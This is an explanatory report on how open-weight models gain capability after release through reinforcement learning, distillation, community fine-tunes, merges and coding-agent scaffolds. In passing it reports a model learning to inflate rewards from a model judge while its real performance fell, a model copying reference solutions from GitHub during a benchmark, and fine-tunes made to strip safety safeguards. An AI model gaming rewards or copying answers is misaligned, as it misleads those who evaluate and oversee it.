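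A model can reach the right number by luck after a wrong argument, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The starting model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. They also found long, self-correcting reasoning among the starting model's answers to the hardest AIME problems, which makes it seem less likely that training created the behavior behind R1-Zero's "wait".

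Another explanation is that training made the answers less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's output to match the starting model's, its results improved slightly but were still worse. Generating 32 answers per question during training, instead of 8, also helped a little, but the starting model still did better.

The researchers had less evidence for their claim that a starting model could easily have produced the trained model's solutions. They based it on the high probabilities that the starting model gave those solutions, but they analyzed only two problems. All the models were much smaller than R1-Zero, and all the tasks could be answered in a single turn. The researchers left open whether much longer training, or practice on tasks with many steps, would give a different result.

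Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its starting model, no matter how many attempts both had. This was only one model, but the result makes sense because a teacher model can supply solutions that the student model would practically never find on its own.

The main reply from 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accepts much of this and blames the missing training signal. In standard training, a model learns only from its own attempts, so problems it never solves give it no successful reasoning to reinforce. A new ability would show on exactly these problems. The paper's full title states its claim that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum usually starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves.

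Shen and colleagues' 2026 chess experiments fit the narrower finding, since reinforcement learning hardly changed what their larger models could solve in 16 attempts. For standard training on small and medium-sized models, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It does not establish a limit for other training methods or for the largest models.

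Greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes the task 1.2% of the time, while at 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time. Someone who can check answers automatically can get part of this benefit by sampling the model before retraining many times, but someone who has to trust the first answer cannot.

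The share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts can give developers a rough estimate of how many it could learn to solve reliably through standard reinforcement learning. The estimate would be generous, because all six training methods that Yue and colleagues compared left first-attempt success more than 40 percentage points below that level. It would not cover distillation, which can add solutions the model never found.

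### Better teachers and data for the same old weights

Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, several months before DeepSeek released R1, so Qwen2.5's developer could not have tested how much the model would gain from training on R1's reasoning. The weights have not changed since, but the data available for training them further has improved quickly. The next table shows successive attempts to turn the 7-billion-parameter version into a reasoning model.

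| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untouched | none | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

All four derivatives had appeared by June 2025. Someone who retrained the model on the first dataset and saw no improvement on AIME 2024 might have concluded that retraining could not improve it much.

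A better teacher explains only part of this progress. Bespoke-Stratos and the first OpenThinker were both trained on R1's outputs, so the gain between them came from adding questions and checking the answers. OpenThinker3 was trained on only about a fifth more examples than OpenThinker2 but scored almost 15 points higher on AIME 2025, after the team improved its choice of questions and changed the teacher.

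Guha and colleagues compared three teachers on the same mathematics questions and found that a weaker model could be the better teacher. Students of QwQ-32B averaged 71.6 on the mathematics tests and students of R1 averaged 64.8, although R1 is the stronger model on most of the tests the team used. R1 scores 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance-exam problems. Students of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, averaged 49.0. On programming, however, the students who had learned mathematics from R1 did better than those who had learned it from QwQ-32B.

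It is not clear why the weaker model taught better, though its reasoning may be easier for a small model to imitate. Whatever the reason, a developer estimating how much others could gain from its weights cannot assume that distilling from the strongest available model shows the worst case.

The choice of questions mattered more than whether the teacher's answers were correct. Students trained on the best source of programming questions scored 17.2 points higher on average, across eight mathematics, programming and science tests, than those trained on the worst. Having the teacher answer each question 16 times was also an effective way to get more data from a good source. Several ways of filtering out bad answers gave no significant improvement over training on all of them. In the s1 dataset, only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions were correct, and the student still improved greatly.

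These findings make later attempts cheaper. The OpenThoughts team paid for more than 1,000 experiments and published its data, so the next group only has to pay for training. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that gains in a hazardous domain also grew with the teacher's capability and the amount of data.

Both distilled models still scored below their teachers. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. The s1 model came within about 3 points of Gemini, but only with extra reasoning time. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but suggests that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

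### Contaminated tests, narrow gains and losses elsewhere

A model's pretraining data may include test questions or close variants of them. Comparing the model before and after retraining does not fully remove this problem, because fine-tuning might help it recall memorised answers. Researchers try to remove overlapping examples from their own training data, but they usually cannot inspect a published model's pretraining data.

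R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems in DeepSeek's evaluation. Those problems came out after R1 was trained, so memorised answers cannot explain most of its success. Guha and colleagues set aside four tests, including AIME 2025, until they had finished designing their training data, and OpenThinker3 still improved greatly on three of them.

Pretraining data can also contain reasoning by other AI models. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI models among the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, and says the base model had seen a good deal of reasoning text. To check that this text did not explain all of the gains from reinforcement learning, DeepSeek applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first of the new reasoning models. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the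 version post-trained by Qwen's developer. Reinforcement learning can therefore help without such examples, though this model scored far below the later ones.

Nearly all the tests in these studies, and most of the training, use problems with short answers that a computer can check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, OpenThinker3 scored 10.2%, slightly below its starting model's 12.7%. Reinforcement learning depends on a reliable checker. When DeepSeek used another model to judge how helpful the answers were, the model being trained learned to earn higher and higher rewards from that judge while its performance in contest programming fell.

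Training for one skill can damage others. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored 46.6% on following precise instructions, down from 58.6% for its base model. Later training fixed most of these problems, but the finished R1 still did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 at following instructions and about 4 points worse on a test of factual questions in Chinese.

Retraining can also weaken safeguards. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of prompts designed to get around the models' safety training, and R1 to 85.9%. A derivative like R1 could score higher on a dangerous-capability test both because it reasons better and because it refuses less.

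## Community fine-tunes in public model repositories

In the experiments above, researchers chose the starting model, the training data and the tests. Most people who retrain open-weight models just want one that writes better stories or answers medical questions better, and they often publish the result without test scores. Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models, hosts more than two million models. These uploads show what thousands of people with very different skills have done with the same published weights, but researchers have had to run most of the comparisons themselves.

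### How people make and record derivatives

Hugging Face distinguishes four kinds of derivative. A fine-tune is a complete set of retrained weights. An adapter, usually made with LoRA, is a separate file that works only with its starting model. A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training. A quantized copy stores the same weights less precisely to save memory. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which many home computers can handle.

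*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 language-model projects, lists quantizing a model to lower its computing requirements among the common forms of reuse. Quantization adds no knowledge or skills and may make the model slightly worse, but it can still raise effective capability by letting someone on a fixed budget run a larger model or sample more answers from the same one.

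Uploaders can add a tag that names the parent model and the kind of change. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives over several generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model (5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies), and the other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes.

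The mix of derivatives differs between models. On 7 January 2026, Qwen3-1.7B-Base had 234 fine-tunes, 26 quantized copies, 10 adapters and 2 merges, according to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026). Counts like these depend on what uploaders choose to enter. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) searched for adapters using both a tag and a configuration file that adapters need to run, and found 50,465 models with both.

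Information about performance is much less complete. Only 67% of the models in Laufer and colleagues' data had a model card, the page where a maker describes a model's uses and test results. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words, and derivatives tended to have shorter cards than their parent models.

### Most derivatives score below the original

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) evaluated 48 public fine-tunes on 16 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The fine-tunes were based on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 12 for each model. Only 12 of the 48 beat their starting model, and the average fine-tune scored 1.1 points lower. Developers made the fine-tunes for a range of purposes, and many probably weren't trying to improve these scores. The researchers also left out the chat formatting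 that some of the models are designed for, which may have lowered those models' scores.

A larger study, *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026), tested about 2,000 models from four family trees, looking for the best derivatives as well as the typical ones. In each tree, the researchers chose the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 others at random, then did the same for adapters where there were enough. Every model answered the same 2,500 questions, split evenly between school science, common sense, general knowledge, short Python programs and school mathematics. The researchers ran each model with and without its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) and kept the better score for each task.

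| Family tree | Models tested | Average model (%) | Best official release (%) | Best derivative (%) | Share above the official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 | about 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 | about 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 | about 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 | about 6% |

The averages come from repeated random picks, and the last column is calculated from the official release's rank in its tree. Across all four trees, roughly 9% of models beat the official release. Kahana and colleagues do not give medians, but on every task the vast majority of models scored more than 10% below the best one, so the median derivative did too. Many uploads were broken or very poor, which pulled the averages down.

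The comparison is a stricter test of derivatives than it may look, because the official releases include the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Outsiders gained 14 points on Mistral 7B, released in 2023, but less than 1 point on Qwen2.5 7B, released a year later. This fits the earlier finding that outsiders have less to gain when a developer has already done a lot of post-training.

Few people used the best derivatives. In the Qwen2.5 3B tree, the official base and instruct models received over 80% of all downloads. Of the 24 winners (one per tree for each of the five tasks and overall), 19 had no performance documentation, and three had scores only for Southeast Asian languages.

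A determined user could still find them with relatively little testing. Kahana and colleagues gave every model in a tree the same 30 questions and kept the best 100. They then tested those on more and more questions, dropping the weakest each time. With an average of 50 questions per model, the search typically found one of the top three or four models in its tree. For the 650 models in the Qwen2.5 7B tree, that means about 32,500 answers instead of 1.6 million.

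### What merging adds

Merging lets people combine other people's training at almost no cost. The simplest method, task arithmetic, works out how much each fine-tune changed every weight and adds all the changes to the starting model:

merged weights = *W*₀ + (*W*₁ − *W*₀) + (*W*₂ − *W*₀) + …

*W*₀ stands for the starting model's weights, and *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on for the fine-tunes' weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.53 in one fine-tune and 0.49 in another, it is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.52 in the merged model.

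Hitit and colleagues merged random selections of their fine-tunes this way. Merges of two models beat the starting model about half the time, and merges of four did 88% of the time. Merging all 12 beat the starting model in all four families, by an average of 1 point, even though most of the 12 were worse than it on their own. Perhaps the useful changes add up while the harmful ones, which differ from one fine-tune to the next, partly cancel out.

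None of the newer merging methods in the study clearly improved on simple addition, and two of them made the models worse. One of these, Iso-C, lowered the average score of Llama 3.2 3B by 2.5 points when it combined all 12 fine-tunes. The same merge produced the study's biggest gain on any single test, about 13% on a test of physical reasoning. A fall in a model's average score can therefore hide a large rise in one ability.

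The paper also reports that merges usually beat the best single fine-tune, but this result is hard to trust because the table shows three-quarters of the individual Qwen3 4B fine-tunes beating the "best" one.

Merged models often have related parents, which can make it hard to tell what the merge added. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes a merge called supermario_v1, built from NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus, which both descended from Beagle14-7B. Turdus had no score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, so the paper used Beagle14-7B's score instead.

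### Derivatives made for one purpose

Fine-tunes look much better when tested on the task they were made for. *LoRA Land* (2024) covers 310 fine-tunes, one for each combination of 10 starting models and 31 tasks, and tests each on its own task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fine-tuning raised the average score from 63.5% to 82.3%.

The best mathematics model that Kahana and colleagues found in the Llama 3.1 8B tree was a fine-tune by the chip company Nvidia. It scored 96.0% on their sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the best official Llama release. The model had few downloads, even though Nvidia had published a result on the same benchmark. Kahana and colleagues had no part in making the model, so the gain they measured is more credible than most.

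A derivative can also improve at something its maker never reported. The maker of one fine-tune of Qwen2.5 3B published its scores for programming in Fortran, an old language used mainly in science. In tests by Kahana and colleagues, the fine-tune scored 73.3% at writing short Python programs, the highest of the 479 models in its tree, compared with 68.6% for the official release.

Medical models have a more mixed record. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they came from. On questions about clinical notes, the medical versions did better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) chose the best prompt for each model separately and found that only two of seven medical models were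 significantly better than their starting models. If a developer tests both models with a prompt chosen to suit the fine-tuned one, the result can show a gain that disappears when each model gets its own best prompt.

*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) also found no advantage for biomedical versions on unfamiliar medical material. It suggests that further training may have caused the models, especially the smaller ones, to lose some of their earlier knowledge.

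Newer medical fine-tunes seem to do better. *Medmarks* (2026), an independent medical benchmark, tested six recent ones and found improvements on most of its datasets. It excluded many others as badly outdated, so the six do not represent medical fine-tunes in general.

One of the six is Baichuan-M2, which the Chinese company Baichuan built in 2025 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Its average win rate against other models was 0.552, compared with 0.500 for Qwen2.5 32B. But *Medmarks* points out that Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before it answers and Qwen2.5 32B does not. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from general reasoning training rather than medical training. Comparing Baichuan-M2 with DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model, which also started from Qwen2.5 32B, would help separate the two effects.

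Some developers fine-tune models for goals other than higher benchmark scores. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to converse more like people, then submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard to see what else had changed. Their overall scores barely moved, and most of the change came from the models getting worse at following precise instructions.

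### How the best derivative improves over time

To know how long to watch a model after release, a developer would need month-by-month scores for its best derivative. The closest thing to this is in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025), which plots each new high score among the derivatives of popular starting models against the number of days since the original's release. The scores are the Open LLM Leaderboard's averages over six tests.

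Llama 3 8B improved by more than 10% within a few days. Mistral 7B and the original Llama 7B kept improving for much longer and gained about 15%. Microsoft's Phi 3 hardly improved, perhaps because Microsoft had already got most of the performance possible from a model of that size. After adjusting for the number of derivatives, Vake and colleagues concluded that the community seems to exhaust most of the useful approaches in about a month.

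That conclusion may reflect people's attention more than the models themselves. The study also shows that a major new release draws much of the experimentation away from older models. Makers also have a reason to hurry. *Racing to Release* (2026) found that the longer after a model's release a derivative is published, the fewer likes it tends to get on Hugging Face, a pattern that held in 11 of the 12 months examined. If the best-resourced makers move to a newer model after a month, progress on the old one will slow even if it could still be improved a lot.

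Vake and colleagues' data also predate DeepSeek-R1. The gains in the reasoning versions of Qwen2.5 7B described earlier came many months after the starting model's release, so tracking that model for only its first month would have missed all of them.

### Why the best score can mislead

People choose which models to submit to a leaderboard, and they tend to submit the ones they expect to do well. Vake and colleagues also kept only the best version when a maker had replaced a model under the same name, and they tracked the best score so far, which can never fall. Their charts show successful attempts but not how many others failed. Kahana and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running the models themselves, but about a quarter of the fine-tunes they chose would not download or run.

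Some makers have trained their models on test questions, by accident or on purpose. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test, and its training data contain a tenth of the questions with their answers. If it memorises all of those, its score rises to 64% (0.9 × 60 + 10), although its ability has not changed. A model made by merging others can inherit memorised answers from any of them. Vake and colleagues excluded models that the leaderboard had flagged, but did not check the others for contamination.

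Choosing the highest of many scores also favours models that were lucky. If 100 equally good models would each solve 83% of all school mathematics problems, and each answered a different set of 500, the luckiest would score about 87%. On a mixed test of 2,500 questions, the luckiest would still score about 2 points too high. Giving every model the same questions, as Kahana and colleagues did, makes this effect smaller but does not remove it. The overall gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points for the two Qwen trees could therefore be mostly luck. The 14-point gain for Mistral and the 12.8-point gain for Nvidia's mathematics model are much too large to be mostly luck. Using one set of questions to choose the best derivative and a new set to measure it would give a fairer figure.

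Self-reported scores are also hard to compare, because makers choose their own test settings. For example, DeepSeek and Guha et al. reported different scores for the same distilled model. A table that mixes makers' scores with independent ones may rank a model first because it was tested under the most generous conditions.

The average derivative is a poor guide to the worst case, because someone who wants to misuse a model will not pick a derivative at random. About 4% of the models in the Qwen2.5 7B tree, or nearly 30 models, beat the official release, and a person needs only one of them. A derivative can also become more dangerous without scoring higher on any general test. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

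People may be able to get more from a model than its best public derivative shows. Kahana and colleagues cut off answers to mathematics and programming questions at 512 tokens, so a derivative that reasons for thousands of tokens might have reached the limit before giving its answer. They also tested five common skills, and a fine-tune for one narrow purpose could have improved a lot on a task they didn't test. Public repositories also contain only what people choose to share. A company may keep its best fine-tune for its own products, and someone who has trained a model to do harm has good reason to keep it private.

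## Software engineering results with the weights held fixed

The derivatives on Hugging Face are new sets of weights, but a better scaffold can also improve the results people get from the original weights. Researchers have studied this most closely in software engineering, where a computer can check the results and one model can attempt the same tasks in several scaffolds. If the weights and tasks stay the same, any difference in scores comes from the scaffold, its settings or luck.

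### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a customer reports that an online shop charges people twice when a payment times out. The scaffold opens a copy of the shop's code in an isolated environment. It sends the model the bug report, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a command that searches the code for the word "timeout". The scaffold runs the command and returns the matching lines. The model requests one of the files containing those lines and finds that the program retries a payment without checking whether the first one went through.

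The model adds the missing check, then writes and runs a short test that simulates a timeout. The new test passes, but one of the project's old tests now fails because the edit broke refunds. The model reads the error message, revises its edit and runs all the tests again. When they pass, it marks the task as finished, and the benchmark runs its own hidden tests on the changed code.

The scaffold runs the model's commands and controls what the model sees next and what it may do. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 300 steps, shortens very long results and stops the model from overwriting a file it hasn't read. It also runs a quick check for mistakes after each edit to a Python file. If a command fails, the model gets the error as text and can try something else. If the model sends the same command five times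 in a row, the scaffold reminds it to change its approach, and it ends the run after eight identical failures.

Some scaffolds do much less. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal version of the older SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Fixed pipelines such as Agentless leave the model fewer choices. The program prompts it to locate the fault and then write a patch, and the model can't run commands of its own.

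The scaffold also has to manage the model's memory, because it sends the history of the task again with every request. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains about 200,000, and the 100 requests together use about 10 million tokens of input. A long run can outgrow the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, and the scaffold then has to delete or summarise part of the history.

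### Why SWE-bench scores are now history

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, in August 2024, and it became the standard test for coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using it. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty (0.276 × 0.594), and a perfect programmer might score no more than 84% if every faulty test rejected their work. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models had also seen some of the solutions in training.

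Changes to the scaffold are another reason to be careful with old scores. On its results page for *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and says it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so part of any rise in its figures around that date could come from the upgrade.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. In one task, the instructions led agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". With open internet access, one leading model also copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved only 237 of those 351 when the researchers blocked GitHub.

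The repaired set has 642 tasks. During a task, agents can contact only the server that runs the model. The best system now solves 99.4%, so the benchmark can still distinguish between weaker models but not between the strongest. The original solutions are public and older than the models, so models may still have memorised some.

These faults matter less when researchers compare two scaffolds for the same model, because both scaffolds are tested on the same flawed tasks and the model has memorized the same solutions. But the faults can still hide a real difference, because neither scaffold can show an advantage on a task that the model always fails or has memorized.

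### The same model in different scaffolds

Some of the widest gaps between scaffolds come from models small enough to run on one graphics chip. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three of these models in six scaffolds on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task once per scaffold and could write up to about 262,000 tokens. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in each scaffold.

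| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 |

SWE-agent was a poor choice for Qwen3-Coder-Next but tied for the best choice for GLM-4.7-Flash. Mistral developed Devstral-Small with the makers of OpenHands, and the model solved more than twice as many tasks in OpenHands as in mini-SWE-agent. On 100 tasks, chance can easily change a score by about five points, but not by 40.

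The fixed designs probably did worse than they could have. Zhao and colleagues allowed Agentless only one patch per task, skipped its internal tests, and left out a testing phase in AutoCodeRover. They also adjusted some scaffolds' limits when runs took too long. Among the four scaffolds that let the model choose its own steps, tokens used per solved task still varied more than 20-fold.

Qwen's developer had reported that Qwen3-Coder-Next scored between 70.6% and 71.3% in three scaffolds. From those figures alone, a reader would conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered.

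The performance of newer models also depends on the scaffold, though some are hardly affected. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models in four scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged four attempts per task. Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on their repaired benchmark, with one counted attempt and 50 minutes per task.

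| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | Terminal-Bench 2 | 37.6 (Codex CLI) | 45.8 (DeepAgents) | 8.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 21.6 (DeepAgents) | 39.6 (OpenCode) | 18.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 30.6 (DeepAgents) | 43.8 (Pi) | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Terminal-Bench 2 | 26.1 (OpenCode) | 28.7 (Pi, Codex CLI) | 2.5 |
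| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6 (mini-SWE-agent) | 96.6 (Pi) | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0 (Pi) | 97.7 (OpenCode) | 1.7 |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1 (Pi) | 91.6 (OpenCode) | 7.5 |

The gaps were calculated from unrounded scores. DeepAgents was the worst scaffold for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 but the best for DeepSeek's model, so a developer can't assume that one scaffold will work best for every model.

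Dan and colleagues calculated that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in which runs succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Still, moving Inkling from the Pi scaffold to OpenCode removed nearly half of its failures. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solved so many tasks that no scaffold could have added much. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold.

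Most of the remaining variation, about 65% of the total, came from differences between runs on the same task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this directly by running seven models in three scaffolds and then repeating the runs unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Where they had enough data to bound the difference between two scaffolds, it was at most 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

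Because of this randomness, it is misleading to count every task that a model solves in at least one scaffold, since each scaffold gives the model another attempt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 62.8% of a set of SWE-bench tasks on average, and 82.2% at least once in four attempts in the same scaffold. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 79 of Zhao and colleagues' tasks in at least one of the six scaffolds, 16 more than in its best scaffold. In *ReCreate* (2026), a model solved 184 issues across five scaffolds but only 147 in the best one. The paper attributes the other 37 to the scaffolds' limitations, but the model also had five attempts at each issue.

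An agent can also fail by never properly submitting its work, which Zhang and colleagues recorded separately from wrong answers. On a test of using ready-made skills to produce files, MiniMax M3 scored 36 in Codex CLI. Just over a third of its attempts there ended properly, and on those it scored about 95. Those may have been the easier tasks, but the model scored 93 over all attempts in OpenCode, so most of the problem was probably in how it worked with Codex CLI.

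A model can finish its attempts properly and still score poorly. On another test, which simulates several days of office work, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 in Codex CLI, where it finished every attempt properly, and 70 in OpenCode, where it finished 88% of them properly.

### Removing one part at a time

Comparing whole scaffolds can't show which part made the difference. Fan and colleagues built one scaffold and removed its parts separately, testing it with three sizes of Nemotron-3 and with Mistral-Medium-3.5. The table gives the success rate on SWE-bench Verified and the average cost per task, both measured with a context window of 128,000 tokens.

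| Scaffold | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral-Medium-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 25.2%, $0.09 | 44.0%, $0.34 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 68.6%, $3.14 |
| Command line only | 10.2%, $0.03 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 69.4%, $1.11 | 45.4%, $1.72 |
| No written plan | 13.6%, $0.02 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.0%, $4.65 |
| No context management | 24.8%, $0.09 | 40.2%, $0.25 | 59.8%, $2.08 | 67.4%, $3.27 |

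**Tools.** The full scaffold has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. When these were removed, the smallest Nemotron kept calling the missing tools, which ended 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The largest Nemotron did better with only a command line and cost less than half as much, because it combined several operations in one command. Without the tools, Mistral's model lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained almost 7 on Terminal-Bench, where it had mostly used the command line even with the full scaffold. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so that gain could be luck. Removing the editing tools also removed the automatic check after each edit, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tools.

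The full scaffold has the model write and update a plan, which it shows the model again at every step. The plan nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate. Without it, 69% of that model's runs ended before any edit, compared with 28% with it. For the two strongest models, the plan cut costs by about 30%, mostly because they repeated fewer checks after an edit, but their success rates fell slightly. These models may well plan without being told to, so the result applies only to the written plan.

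Context management deletes or summarises old material when the history gets too long. With a window of 128,000 tokens, it added less than 3 points on average. With 32,000 tokens, it added about 36, because 79% of the runs without it outgrew the window and stopped. The better models lost the most without it. At 32,000 tokens, removing the full version lowered the smallest Nemotron's score by 12 points, the middle one's by 31, the largest one's by 49 and that of Mistral's model by 51. Strong models probably lose more because they can solve tasks that take many steps. Someone with too little memory for a long context could therefore gain a great deal from better context management.

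Deleting old command output worked about as well on average as having the model summarise the history. Deleting first and summarising only when necessary was usually cheapest. Fan and colleagues also let the models retrieve deleted text, but the models rarely did so, and their results didn't improve.

**Error recovery.** Fan and colleagues kept error recovery the same in every run, so they did not measure its effect. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes one Terminal-Bench task in which GLM-5 ended its run despite several failed checks. After a change to the scaffold, it repaired the failure before finishing, but this is only one case. Dan and colleagues found that, for all three of their models, the odds of success were roughly twice as high when the agent ran tests after its last edit. This correlation does not show that testing caused the success, since an agent may be more likely to reach this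 stage on tasks it finds manageable.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Developers now train many models inside agent programs, rewarding them for planning, running code and fixing mistakes over many steps. According to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), this training may have built into the weights abilities that a scaffold used to supply. In that paper's machine-learning tasks, an elaborate search procedure helped weaker models, but stronger ones did as well or better in one plain session. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 to 2.7 points as Qwen's models improved.

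Extra tools can make a model perform worse. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models worked through chains of requests to change the same code base. No model completed more chains in any of the three richer scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower in Codex CLI than in mini-SWE-agent. Its regression rate, which measures how often new work breaks something that worked before, rose from 26% to between 36% and 62% in the richer scaffolds.

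The gap between scaffolds also seems to shrink with later Kimi models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 15-point difference for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. The gap was 13 points for K2.7 on Terminal-Bench 2 and under 2 for K3 on SWE-Bench Pro V2. But the benchmarks differ, and K3 solved at least 96% of its tasks in every scaffold, so it might show a larger gap on a harder benchmark.

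In *Beyond the Model*, OpenCode helped with open-ended work on whole code repositories only once models reached a certain level, the reverse of the paper's SWE-bench result. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) summarises a study by Starace that compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. The scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 points, and on the harder questions, the most capable model gained the most. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold.

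The largest recent jump came from a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark gives models unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores how efficiently they solve each level compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard scaffold, which ARC Prize uses to compare all developers' models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

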